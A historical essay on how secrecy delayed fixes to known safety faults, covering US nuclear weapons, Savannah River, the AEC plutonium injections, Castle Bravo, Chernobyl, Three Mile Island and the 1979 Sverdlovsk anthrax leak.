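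Fowler then put the warning in a letter to Graves dated 15 November 1974, which Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985) reprints. He wrote that every aircraft-delivered weapon then in the stockpile fell short when judged against realistic accidents. Engineers had designed most of them for storage in bunkers, but since the early 1960s the military had kept many on aircraft, ready for war. Fowler proposed retiring or refitting seven types and replacing four others over the next decade. Until then, Stevens adds, he wanted the AEC to inform the Secretary of Defense and recommend keeping these weapons on alert only for missions that national security absolutely required.

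The first twelve copies of the letter went to AEC officials and the weapons laboratories, and none went to Congress or the Pentagon. Pentagon officials soon learned of it. According to Stevens, they and the AEC mostly delayed by asking for detailed studies of each weapon. When Graves and Donald Cotter, the Pentagon's senior nuclear official, visited Sandia, its staff showed them circuit boards and other parts damaged by fire and crushing. Both men reacted angrily. According to the National Security Archive's summary of Stevens's history (2022), they took the display as a challenge to how they managed the stockpile. Sandia kept giving the briefing, and by 1990 about 5,000 people had heard it, including generals and several civilian heads of the military services.

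A joint study of the stockpile in 1975 and 1976 found that engineers could not predict how weapons would behave in some accidents, or even calculate how unsafe the weapons were. According to a later Sandia review in the National Security Archive's collection, senior officials reasoned that since no accidental nuclear explosion had happened yet, they could order more studies and wait for better weapons instead of replacing the whole stockpile.

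In March 1979 James Wade, chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, accepted refits for several weapons. He deferred a decision on the Short-Range Attack Missile, or SRAM, which bombers carried on alert, until the Air Force had reviewed the missile's safety and studied a possible new one. Even the approved work went slowly. Sandia began developing a refit for the B28 bomb in April 1979, lost a year to production funding problems, and expected the first kits to reach the Air Force in April 1983, more than eight years after Fowler's letter. Work on another warhead stalled while the Army and the Department of Energy argued over the design.

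In September 1980 a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons, including SRAMs, caught fire on the ground at Grand Forks, North Dakota. It burned for about three hours, but a strong wind blew the flames away from the weapons.

### Why the missile came off alert

In 1988 a panel led by Gordon Moe, a consultant, reviewed weapon safety for the Department of Energy and found that attention to safety had waned. Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, had a draft letter to the Undersecretary of Energy about the Short-Range Attack Missile (SRAM). He softened it, sent it to a lower official instead and got no answer.

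On 26 April 1989, Senator John Glenn visited Sandia while campaigning for a colleague and heard Peurifoy's briefing. Glenn asked whether the new Secretary of Energy, James Watkins, knew about the problem, and said he would raise it with him on their upcoming trip. The department then rehired Moe to brief Watkins and the new Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney. Moe insisted that Peurifoy attend. Peurifoy's superior refused to pay for the trip, but Sandia's new president gave in.

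Officials below the two secretaries continued to resist. According to Stevens, junior officers on the staffs of both departments opposed including the SRAM in the annual safety report to the President. Robert Barker, a senior Pentagon official, required a new study to estimate exact probabilities, although the Department of Energy had long argued that nobody could predict the hardware's behaviour well enough to do so. His demand put the burden of proof on those who thought the missile unsafe, but the study supported them when it appeared in July 1990.

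By then the dispute was public. In May 1990 the directors of the three weapons laboratories told senators that the missiles should come off alert bombers. A Washington Post story carried in the Roanoke Times (1990) reported that their unanimous advice seemed to surprise both departments. Cheney removed the missiles temporarily in June and permanently in December. Stevens scorned the idea that the directors had forced the decision. He said they had been caught unprepared themselves.

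The House Armed Services Committee also asked three physicists to examine the whole stockpile. Sidney Drell chaired the panel, and Drell, Foster and Townes (1990) published an extract of their findings as *Nuclear Warhead Safety*. Cheney had acted on the SRAM before the panel reported, though people often credit the panel with the change. The panel gave the public a broad, unclassified account of the problem and prompted a joint safety policy from the two departments in 1991. Retiring weapons then resolved much of the remaining problem. By the mid-1990s the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation, judged in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that the retirements had helped resolve most of the panel's concerns.

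### Secrecy, money or readiness?

The people who could have fixed these weapons knew about the fault. Sandia's managers worried about the laboratory's reputation and research budget, while Pentagon officials wanted bombers ready to fly and expected new weapons to solve the problem. None of these motives depends on secrecy, and open industries also leave known faults in place. After a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner in 1972, investigators published the cause, but the same kind of failure on another DC-10 killed 346 people in 1974.

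Secrecy protected officials from the consequences of refusing to act. Peurifoy could brief 5,000 people with clearances, but he could not lawfully give a reporter the classified details. Cheney's first order came more than fifteen years after Fowler's letter, but only about fourteen months after Glenn's visit and two weeks after the first newspaper stories. Officials who had resisted internal criticism for years gave way quickly once outsiders could ask about the faults.

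The end of the Cold War complicates this comparison. The Berlin Wall opened between Glenn's visit and Cheney's order, and keeping bombers on alert soon mattered much less. President George H. W. Bush took them all off alert in September 1991. A defence secretary in 1982 might have resisted the same publicity. It also matters that Glenn learned of the problem in a private briefing, before any newspaper printed it. Sandia's engineers needed to reach someone with power over both departments, and they could brief a legislator with a clearance without publishing a bomb's design. Cost, readiness and pride probably produced the refusal, and secrecy let it last longer. The record does not show how much of the fifteen-year delay each caused.

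Secrecy also made it harder for later engineers to learn from the episode. Stevens wrote a less sensitive version of his history that could circulate widely among weapons specialists, but the Department of Energy raised its classification. The National Security Archive requested the history in March 2014 and published it, with deletions, in November 2022.

### Thirty incidents at Savannah River

The chemical company Du Pont ran the Savannah River Plant in South Carolina for the government. The plant's reactors made plutonium and tritium, a form of hydrogen, for nuclear weapons. In August 1988, operators had trouble restarting one of them, the P reactor. *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-Reactor at Savannah River* (GAO, 1988), a report by Congress's auditors, says the operators told neither their managers nor the Department of Energy about the problem until the reactor shut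 itself down. They also waited until the next day to tell the department about a small rise in power.

In the Alliance for Nuclear Accountability's *Savannah River*, a Senate investigator recalled that someone slipped him a report on thirty earlier safety lapses and near misses while he was looking into the failed restart. Two congressional committees made the list public at a hearing on 30 September 1988, and newspapers reported that the plant had hidden accidents for up to 31 years. The list included only the incidents Du Pont considered most significant.

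Accounts differ about who knew. In November 1988 *Physics Today* reported that top officials of the weapons agencies had routinely not been told about the plant's troubles since 1953, and that apparently only local and regional managers had known. Fort Freedom's *No "Runaway," No Cover-Up at Savannah River*, a partisan defense of the plant, replied that the plant had run a formal reporting system since 1967 and had sent the department daily, monthly and half-yearly reports. Both accounts can be true if the reports reached the department's regional office and went no further. The incidents were hidden from the public and apparently from Washington, but not from everyone in government. The defense also insisted that these were "incidents", not accidents, and had hurt nobody. That is a fair point about the damage, but near misses are useful because they can warn managers before anyone is hurt.

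Classification was only part of the cause. The civilian regulator's files on power reactors were largely public, whereas the government had exempted its weapons reactors from that regulator's oversight, so no outside body regularly judged the reactors at Savannah River. Managers were also under pressure to produce tritium, which decays and has to be replenished. Pentagon sources told Physics Today that a shortage could endanger national security by the following summer. The Senate investigator recalled that safety experts hired from the civilian regulator and the nuclear navy were appalled to see operators bypass basic warnings, and that weapons managers tried to thwart these experts.

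Some officials also kept unclassified criticism from circulating. William Lawless, a Department of Energy engineer at the plant, wrote an unclassified report criticising how it stored some nuclear waste, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DOE and its own nuclear waste*. His superiors never finalised the report, so it was not routinely available to the public. One of them said its information was too old and Du Pont had already adopted several of its recommendations. Lawless replied that the decision had kept experts outside the department from checking his work.

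After the shutdown, one reactor ran briefly in 1992, but none returned to regular production. Congress had by then created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to review such plants from outside the department.

### Classifying an embarrassment

Officials have sometimes used classification to hide wrongdoing. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retains it, in most cases without telling them what it was. On 17 April 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood Jr. of the AEC wrote that the agency should release no document about experiments on humans that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". He wrote that such documents should be classified secret, according to the text quoted in the Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad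 publicity fueled secrecy* (1994).

The memo became public through the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Bill Clinton had set up to investigate this research. In *The AEC's Reaction*, part of its 1995 final report, the committee concluded that the AEC kept the injections secret to protect its public image and avoid legal liability, apparently not to protect national security.

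The order soon affected ordinary safety records. In May 1947 H. A. Fidler, the official who had received Haywood's memo, noted that declassification staff were treating both routine health checks on plant workers and accidents in which plutonium entered someone's body as human experiments. According to a footnote in the Department of Energy's copy of the committee's report, another colonel wanted to limit the rule to deliberate experiments. Under the staff's broader reading, an order meant to prevent lawsuits would also have kept accident data from doctors and engineers who could use it.

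The AEC responded to the injections by setting conditions for future research on people, so it saw that something was wrong. But it hid the episode from the patients, who could therefore neither seek suitable care nor sue. Secrecy may have misled officials too. In 1950, one official denied that such experiments existed. The Harvard Crimson's *Official Denied Existence of Govt Radiation* reported that Jonathan Moreno, who worked for the committee, could not tell whether the official was lying or had never been told.

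### Castle Bravo

Designers in the same program made a very large error about lithium in the Castle Bravo bomb, but secrecy probably contributed little to it. The United States exploded the bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. It produced 15 megatons instead of the 5 or 6 its designers expected.

The fuel contained two forms of lithium, about 40% lithium-6 and 60% lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it makes helium and tritium, and the tritium then fuses and releases energy. Lithium-7 was the form that the designers had discounted, but a fast enough neutron can break it apart as well:

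⁶Li + n → ⁴He + ³H

⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

The second reaction also makes tritium (³H) and leaves a neutron free to cause another reaction. The part of the fuel that was supposed to be inert therefore added a great deal to the explosion. Harold Agnew, who later directed Los Alamos, recalled that the physicists had missed the reaction entirely.

On the present evidence, ignorance explains this error better than secrecy does. The designers did not know about the reaction, and compartmentalization had not kept it from them. Their laboratory encouraged internal discussion. Secrecy did stop them from showing the design to outside nuclear physicists, one of whom might have questioned the assumption, but nobody has shown that an outsider would have caught the error.

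Secrecy mattered more in what followed. Commanders went ahead with the test although the winds had become less favourable, and radioactive ash fell on more than 200 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. One of the fishermen died that September. Japanese doctors wanted to know what the ash contained, but American officials would not disclose its full composition, which could reveal how the bomb worked.

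Japanese chemists analysed the fallout themselves and found uranium-237, which forms when a fast neutron knocks another neutron out of ordinary uranium. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944, learned of this from the Japanese biophysicist Yasushi Nishiwaki. He worked out that most of the bomb's energy must have come from splitting ordinary uranium packed around the fusion fuel, which made the bomb far more radioactive than the public had supposed. Ralph Lapp's later account of Goldsboro misstated the bombs' power, but his work on fallout was more accurate. He estimated from public information that fallout from one such bomb could endanger people across thousands of square miles, and he began publishing warnings in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in late 1954.

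The AEC had its own measurements but did not publish a full account until 15 February 1955, almost a year after the test. It then confirmed that the explosion had contaminated about 7,000 square miles so badly that people there might have had to take shelter or leave at once to survive. Until then, cities planning for nuclear war had no official figure for how far downwind they would need to protect people.

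## Did secrecy leave the Chernobyl reactor's known faults uncorrected?

Soviet designers also left known faults in the Chernobyl reactor uncorrected for years. Thousands of people with clearances had heard about the danger in the American weapons program, but the operators in Chernobyl's control room had not heard about the reactor's faults.

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986 during a safety test. It was an RBMK, a type of reactor that supplied electricity to the civilian grid but came from the secret part of the Soviet nuclear industry. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, whose name concealed its work on nuclear weapons, was responsible for the design. Until 1984, the body that supervised nuclear safety belonged to the same ministry. A separate Ministry of Energy ran Chernobyl and most of the other plants.

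### Two faults in the design

An RBMK has about 1,700 tubes of uranium fuel running through a block of graphite. The graphite slows neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going. Water flows through the tubes to carry away heat, and some of it boils into steam that drives the turbines. The water also absorbs some neutrons. When more of the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons, so the power rises and boils still more water. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, where a "void" is a steam bubble.

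The strength of this effect depended on how much fuel the reactor had used and how many control rods were in it. Engineers measure it in units of β, the small share of neutrons that appear after a delay. The delay gives machinery time to respond. If a disturbance adds more than 1β, the reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, and power can multiply within a second. The RBMK's designers had calculated that a reactor losing its cooling water would gain about 2β and then shut itself down. Calculations from 1980 onwards gave about 5β and no shutdown, according to a 1991 Soviet inquiry reprinted in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992).

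The other fault was in the control rods, which absorb neutrons and so reduce power. A 4.5-metre length of graphite hung below each rod to keep water out of the channel when the rod was up. When the rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the 7-metre core, with about 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so power at the bottom of the core could rise before the absorbing part of the rod arrived. Full insertion took 18 seconds, compared with two to four in other types of reactor, according to the plant's own history, *Reasons and scale of the accident*.

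This did little harm if enough rods were already partly in the core, because those rods began absorbing neutrons as soon as they moved. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 inserted rods, but the control room had no gauge for this number. A computer about 50 metres away took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it.

On the night of the accident, the operators let the power fall too low and pulled out almost all the rods to raise it again. They ran the test at 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700, with the equivalent of about seven rods inserted. Later calculations showed that with so few inserted, pressing the emergency shutdown button would increase reactivity for the first eight seconds. An operator pressed it when the test ended. The falling rods probably raised the power at the bottom of the core, boiling water raised it further, and the reactor blew apart. The IAEA's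 advisers cautioned that the cause of the surge might never be known for certain.

### The accident at Leningrad

The clearest early warning came on 30 November 1975 at unit 1 of the Leningrad plant, the first RBMK. Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024), in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, reconstructed the event mostly from the memoirs of people who worked there. An operator disconnected the wrong turbine, and the reactor shut down automatically. Xenon, the gas that had stopped the wartime reactor at Hanford, built up in the core. To return to full power quickly, the operators broke the rules and withdrew nearly all the control rods. The reaction restarted in only one part of the core, which overheated. A fuel channel burst, and the plant had to remove nearly a hundred damaged fuel bundles.

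The weapons ministry ran the Leningrad plant, so it investigated the accident there itself. By May 1976 its commission understood that the steam effect was a serious problem and that the reactor needed a faster way to shut down, but the official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the fuel channel. Ministry of Energy staff were preparing to run the same type of reactor at Kursk and Chernobyl, but they could neither join the inquiry nor read its findings. Vitaly Borets, a Chernobyl trainee at Leningrad, went to the control room the day after the accident and asked to see the log. Staff refused because the plant's director had forbidden them to share such information with the Ministry of Energy.

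The accident led to changes. Engineers used richer fuel to make the reactor more stable, and added control rods and automatic controls for local power. According to Yusov and colleagues, engineers also set the 15-rod minimum. But nobody built the faster shutdown system until after 1986, and the richer fuel did not solve the problem, because the steam effect again approached 5β as the fuel burned.

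Chernobyl's operators therefore knew the 15-rod rule but not the most important reasons for it. They thought it helped them keep power even across the core. A 1980 study by the design institute had found that withdrawing rods also strengthened the steam effect, but the designers did not explain this danger to the operators. Feynman had warned the army at Oak Ridge that people could not follow safety rules they did not understand.

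Secrecy between the two ministries clearly kept people from learning from the Leningrad accident of 30 November 1975. Operators' fear of punishment for lost electricity and managers' routine practice of putting production ahead of the rules also contributed to the trouble at Leningrad. One anonymous witness claimed that the plant hid details from its own ministry's commission as well. Openness could not have changed the decision to approve the technical design of Chernobyl's units 3 and 4, because the Soviet government made it the day after the accident, before anyone could have investigated.

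### Chernobyl's own warnings

In September 1982, fuel failed in Chernobyl's unit 1. There is less evidence about this accident than about the one at Leningrad in 1975. The plant's history lists the 1982 accident among those the authorities concealed, and the IAEA's advisers found that the two accidents led to very limited changes at most. Some of Chernobyl's staff must have known about an accident in their own plant, so compartmentalized information is a weaker explanation for the uncorrected faults here than in the Leningrad case.

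In late 1983, engineers starting up Chernobyl's unit 4 and the first reactor at Ignalina, in Soviet Lithuania, measured the rod effect directly. On 23 December, the Kurchatov Institute, the RBMK's scientific supervisor, wrote that an emergency shutdown after a drop to half power might add reactivity, and that closer study would probably reveal other dangerous situations. Specialists proposed redesigning the rods, studying how the reactor would behave in an accident and, in the meantime, limiting how many rods operators could fully withdraw.

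NIKIET, the institute that designed the reactor, took a calmer view. Its deputy head, Yuri Cherkashov, wrote on 2 February 1984 that this was "a known phenomenon" and that engineers had already made decisions about it. He said the partly inserted rods had always cancelled the effect when all the rods fell together. The history website Forgotten Chernobyl published a translation of his letter. The site's introduction attributes the letter to Ignalina's operators, but the signature is Cherkashov's.

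His measurements help explain his confidence. The worst single manual rod had added only 0.01β, and the 24 emergency rods together had added 0.03β. But the reactor had 211 rods. If 200 of them each added as much as the worst manual rod, the total would be 2β, enough for a runaway. If each added as much as the average emergency rod, the total would be 0.25β. The effects of different rods do not simply add up, so neither figure is a prediction, but the gap between them was a good reason to do the careful study the Kurchatov Institute had recommended.

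Cherkashov listed several remedies, including lengthening the joint between rod and graphite to remove the water below the graphite. In the meantime, he proposed that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 rods and keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. But the 1991 inquiry found that this would have allowed a reactor to run with the equivalent of only three to five rods inserted, far below the existing minimum.

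No plant adopted even this limit before the accident. The letter's mailing list included the directors of Chernobyl, Kursk, Smolensk and Ignalina, so the information had passed from one ministry to the other, as it had failed to do in 1975. According to Chernobyl NPP, managers at every RBMK plant knew about the rod effect, but the operating staff did not. In December 1984 a government council approved some safety improvements for existing RBMKs, but its expert commissions had overlooked features that later proved important at Chernobyl.

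Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for this failure than for the one after Leningrad. The designers told the plants' directors about the fault, and no known document shows that a secrecy rule stopped the directors from telling their operators. The IAEA's advisers thought people had widely assumed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. Secrecy probably made this assumption easier to keep, because no independent body examined the design. The safety report did not list the ways the reactor broke Soviet safety rules, and the regulator approved it anyway.

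### From blaming operators to blaming the design

In August 1986, Soviet experts described the accident to foreign specialists at an IAEA meeting in Vienna. They blamed it on "an extremely improbable combination" of rule violations by the operators. They acknowledged the steam effect but did not mention the rod fault. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the IAEA's director general, found their explanation plausible and largely adopted it in its first report, INSAG-1.

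Foreign analysts discovered the omission by doing their own calculations. The Soviet delegation had released data on the rods' positions and the reactor's power. When some analysts put these data into their models, they had difficulty reproducing the surge from steam alone, so they proposed the rods as another mechanism. Soviet experts acknowledged the fault at another meeting in Vienna in 1987. Explaining the explosion was easier than predicting it would have been. Still, people without access to the full design identified, in about a year, a fault that the Soviet experts had left out.

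Soviet officials knew more than they published. By early June 1986, reports to the government's accident commission had identified several design defects. According to the plant's history, the authorities publicised only the commission's criticism of Chernobyl's managers. The plant has an interest in blaming the designers, but the 1991 inquiry confirms that the papers for Vienna left out defects investigators already knew about. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) describe a July 1986 Politburo meeting where officials from different agencies tried to blame one another. In 1987 a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, and its deputy chief engineer, Anatoly Dyatlov, to ten years each.

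INSAG revised its account in its 1992 report, INSAG-7, which drew on two Soviet inquiries. The report put much more weight on the reactor's design, the lack of independent review and the failure to share experience between plants. INSAG also withdrew some of the accusations against the operators, acknowledging, for example, that no rule had prohibited running the reactor below 700 megawatts or using all eight main pumps at once. But it still criticised them for changing the test as they went along when the reactor was far from its planned state.

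### Did secrecy make the accident inevitable?

Two physicists, Alexander Shlyakhter and Richard Wilson, made the strongest case against secrecy in their 1992 article *Chernobyl*. They argued that Soviet society was divided into compartments, and that people in one knew little about the others. When an organisation hides its accidents, others can learn only from their own. Shlyakhter and Wilson cited Dyatlov's testimony that he had not known about earlier accidents at reactors of the same type. They also thought officials used secrecy to hide their own incompetence, so it protected bad designers and managers as well as state secrets.

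The evidence from Leningrad supports much of this argument, since an order kept useful knowledge from people who needed it. The argument also explains failures after the accident. Before the Vienna meeting, a Soviet expert removed about six pages on contamination in Belarus and Russia from the official report, saying he had orders to. The authorities then classified the report at home, so foreign specialists could read what Soviet citizens could not. Officials in Belarus, fearing panic, stopped private appeals telling parents not to give children milk. Milk was a major source of radioactive iodine in the first weeks, so people lost the chance to protect themselves.

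But "inevitable" is too strong if it refers to secrecy alone. Shlyakhter and Wilson themselves wrote that accidents rarely have a single cause and that more than one action can prevent them. A better control rod would have removed one danger even if no documents had been made public. Running the test at 700 megawatts might also have prevented the explosion, although the 1991 inquiry said engineers still had to check this by calculation.

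In a 1987 paper that the Soviet inquiry quoted, V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute also called such an accident inevitable, but he blamed bad science. He said the reactor's scientific managers had studied its physics too little, ignored conflicting results and given the designers faulty calculation methods. Soviet computers and models were also poor. Secrecy may have let these weaknesses last by excluding critics, but it did not create all of them. The designers could have recalculated the rod effect in 1984 without asking anyone outside their institutes.

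### The warning at Davis-Besse

The United States had a chance to show that a more open system would do better. On 24 September 1977, the reactor at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant near Toledo, Ohio, lost part of the water supply that removed its heat. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to release it but then failed to close, so cooling water kept escaping. Derivan's *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* gives the view of the shift supervisor on duty.

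The operators misread the situation because of the gauge on the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's water. The gauge showed a high water level, which normally meant that the reactor had plenty of water. In fact, water was boiling elsewhere in the system, and the steam was pushing more water into the tank. The operators turned off the emergency pumps while the reactor was losing water. After more than 20 minutes, they noticed the open valve and closed another one to stop the leak. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors in the United States, records in *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* that the pressurizer level had reached its maximum.

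Davis-Besse was running at only 9% power, so the mistake did no serious damage. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, saw that the same mistake could do serious damage at another plant. Joe Kelly proposed new instructions for customers in a memo on 1 November 1977. Devanney says in *A Little Background*, a strongly opinionated history, that the company's training department dismissed the proposal, partly because of a turf dispute. Kelly's colleague Bert Dunn later confirmed in a sworn deposition, held by the NRC, that the two had discussed their concerns before Kelly wrote the memo.

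Dunn tried again in a memo of 9 February 1978, *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (Dunn, 1978). He warned that at full power the same event would quite possibly have uncovered the reactor's fuel and damaged it. He proposed that operators keep the emergency pumps running until either a second set of pumps had supplied more water than the first for a stable period of about ten minutes, or pressure had returned to normal and the water was cool enough not to boil. Dunn had diagnosed the problem clearly and proposed a usable remedy, but the company did not send the instructions to its customers in time.

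An NRC official also warned in January 1978 that operators might make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, analysed how the water level could rise while pressure fell. His work reached Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and a committee of outside safety advisers. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, none of these warnings led to a notice to the companies that ran the reactors.

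On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators thought it had closed. Because the water level in the pressurizer was high, they cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak continued for more than two hours, and much of the core overheated. The commission that investigated the accident concluded that the emergency pumps would have prevented this damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left them running.

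Warnings can fail to spread even without state secrecy, as they did in the 18 months between the Davis-Besse incident and the Three Mile Island accident. Babcock & Wilcox's engineers and the American regulator were free to warn the company's customers, but the knowledge did not reach the control room. Much the same happened to the Soviet warning about the control rods after 1984, so it would be unfair to blame secrecy for all of the Soviet delay.

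The American system gave more people a chance to catch the problem. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority could study another company's reactor and send his concerns to its manufacturer and the regulator. Under Soviet rules, a trainee from Chernobyl could not read the log of an accident at the same kind of reactor he was learning to run. One comparison cannot show how much this difference matters on average.

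### What changed afterwards

The difference was greater after an accident. In October 1979, seven months after Three Mile Island, the presidential commission published its findings and its staff printed Dunn's memo in full. Other companies could see both the technical mistake and the failure to pass on the warning. The Soviet commission's report on the Leningrad accident was still unpublished in 2024, according to Yusov and colleagues.

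The Soviet Union changed its reactors quickly after Chernobyl. Officials announced the main technical measures within a month and a half, which suggests that the earlier delay was not due to a lack of ideas. The table shows changes they later reported to the IAEA.

| Feature of the RBMK | Before the accident | Changes reported by 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum equivalent rods in the core | 15 | 30 |
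| Time for full rod insertion | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Separate fast shutdown system | None | 24 rods, acting in under 2.5 seconds |
| Water below a raised rod's graphite | About 1.25 metres | Removed by a new rod design |
| Fuel enrichment | 2% | 2.4% |
| Minimum power for steady operation | No set limit | 700 megawatts of heat |

The institutions changed more slowly. The 1991 inquiry complained that the Soviet Union still had no law on nuclear power and that its regulators lacked the money, staff and legal authority to do their job. No single organisation was fully responsible for a plant's safety, because ministries, designers and operators each controlled part of it.

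American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 in response to the accident at Three Mile Island. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island had recommended that the industry set and police its own standards as well as obey the government's. INPO collects reports of incidents, sends warnings to other plants and inspects each plant with teams that include engineers from other companies. It keeps its plant evaluations from the public, partly so that staff will speak frankly. Outsiders therefore find it hard to judge INPO's work, but its warnings can still reach every company that needs them.

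After Chernobyl, operators on both sides of the Cold War created a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which held its founding meeting in Moscow in May 1989. Its members exchange incident reports and review one another's plants. An engineer at one RBMK could now learn about a failure at another through an organisation that belonged to neither plant's ministry.

These exchanges help only if managers act on what they learn. The American regulator warned in 1988 that leaking boric acid could corrode reactor parts. Davis-Besse had been a member of INPO for more than two decades when workers there discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water.

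## What happened to safety in secret biological weapons programs?

The Soviet government hid its entire biological weapons program, whereas at Chernobyl it hid the reactor's faults but not the plant itself. The weapons program also became illegal in 1975, when the Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention. That treaty, which it had signed in 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. An official who reported an accident honestly would also have been reporting a breach of the treaty.

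*The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) traces the Soviet program to a secret decree of 1928. By the late 1980s about 60,000 people worked in it, some at Ministry of Defence institutes and others at Biopreparat, a network of some 40 sites disguised as a civilian drug business. Outside inspectors could not ask to see the program because it did not officially exist.

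### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Compound 19, a military microbiology institute, was in the south of the city. Anthrax mainly affects grazing animals, and people who catch it naturally nearly always do so through the skin, but most of the Sverdlovsk victims had breathed it in.

The best-known account of the cause comes from Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected to the United States in 1992. In his memoir he wrote that a technician removed a clogged filter from an exhaust and left a note for his supervisor. The supervisor went home without copying the note into the logbook. The next shift checked the log, saw nothing unusual and started the machines, which ran for several hours before someone noticed that the filter was missing.

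Alibek did not work at Sverdlovsk and heard the story from colleagues. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* also mentions the missing filter, but Alibek is the only source for the forgotten log entry. Other officials have supported the general claim that an accident happened. The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak* names Boris Yeltsin, who ran the region for the Communist Party in 1979 and later became Russia's president, and Andrei Mironyuk, who headed a special department in the local military district. Some Russian officials still blame tainted meat.

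From the start, the official explanation for the outbreak was that people had eaten or handled meat from sick animals, an account repeated in Soviet medical journals. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that the military told nobody what the outbreak really was, not even the local health authorities, who might have saved more lives if they had known.

The case records in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) indicate the harm this silence did. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. Doctors had to work out the disease for themselves, and a laboratory confirmed anthrax only on 11 April. By the end of that day, at least 21 of the 66 victims in the records were dead. Victims most often fell ill nine or ten days after breathing in the spores, and one who later died fell ill after 43 days. Doctors can often prevent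 the disease by giving antibiotics before symptoms start, and a warning on the day of the release would have come before anyone was ill. Nobody outside the program knows when Compound 19's commanders realised what had happened.

Because of the false explanation, some of the help also went to the wrong places. Officials put up posters about uninspected meat, and they burned meat at highway checkpoints. Medical teams disinfected patients' kitchens and gave antibiotics to the people they lived with. But many victims had breathed in the spores at work. Eighteen of the patients worked at one ceramics factory, ten of them in a single large building with about 450 daytime staff. A doctor who knew the anthrax was airborne would have wanted to treat the other workers in that building as well as the patients' families. The city did offer a vaccine from mid-April, and about 80% of the 59,000 people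 eligible took it.

### How the wind gave the source away

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, spent years asking Soviet officials to let independent scientists visit the city. In 1988 two of the Soviet physicians involved came to the United States instead and presented the meat theory in detail. Meselson and several of his future co-authors were capable reviewers, but they had seen only what the Soviet side chose to show them. They thought the theory plausible, though they wanted more evidence.

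The investigators reached Sverdlovsk in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so the team relied on gravestones, interviews with relatives, and a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate families. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue and notes from 42 autopsies, which showed that the victims had inhaled anthrax spores.

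The team then worked out where 66 patients had probably been in the daytime during the first week of April. This placed 60 of them in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Nine patients had neither lived nor regularly worked in this part of the city, but five of them had attended army reserve classes that began on Monday 2 April at a base next to Compound 19. Livestock had also died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

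Airport weather reports established the date as 2 April, when the wind blew along this line from four in the morning until seven in the evening. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of the reports recorded wind from that direction. The first people fell ill on 4 April, and the first animals with a documented diagnosis died on 5 April. Tainted meat could hardly have produced a strip of cases that matched one day's wind, because shoppers would have carried it home in every direction.

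This evidence also conflicts with parts of Alibek's story. He dated the accident to the last Friday in March, three days before the reservists arrived. He also thought that workers hosing down the city had stirred up spores and caused a second wave of illness. But Meselson and colleagues found that new fatal cases declined steadily, as they would after a single release. Alibek was unreliable on these details but may still be right about the filter.

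Estimates of the toll differ.

| Source | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet physicians' account, 1988 | 96 | 64 |
| Russian government's compensation list | Not given | 68 |
| Meselson and colleagues | 77 identified | 66 |
| Tucker and Zilinskas | At least 235 | At least 85 |

Meselson and colleagues added one unidentified man to the government's list and removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax. They traced only 11 survivors, so their count of cases is probably too low. Tucker and Zilinskas do not explain their higher figures. Nobody can settle the number of cases without the hospital records.

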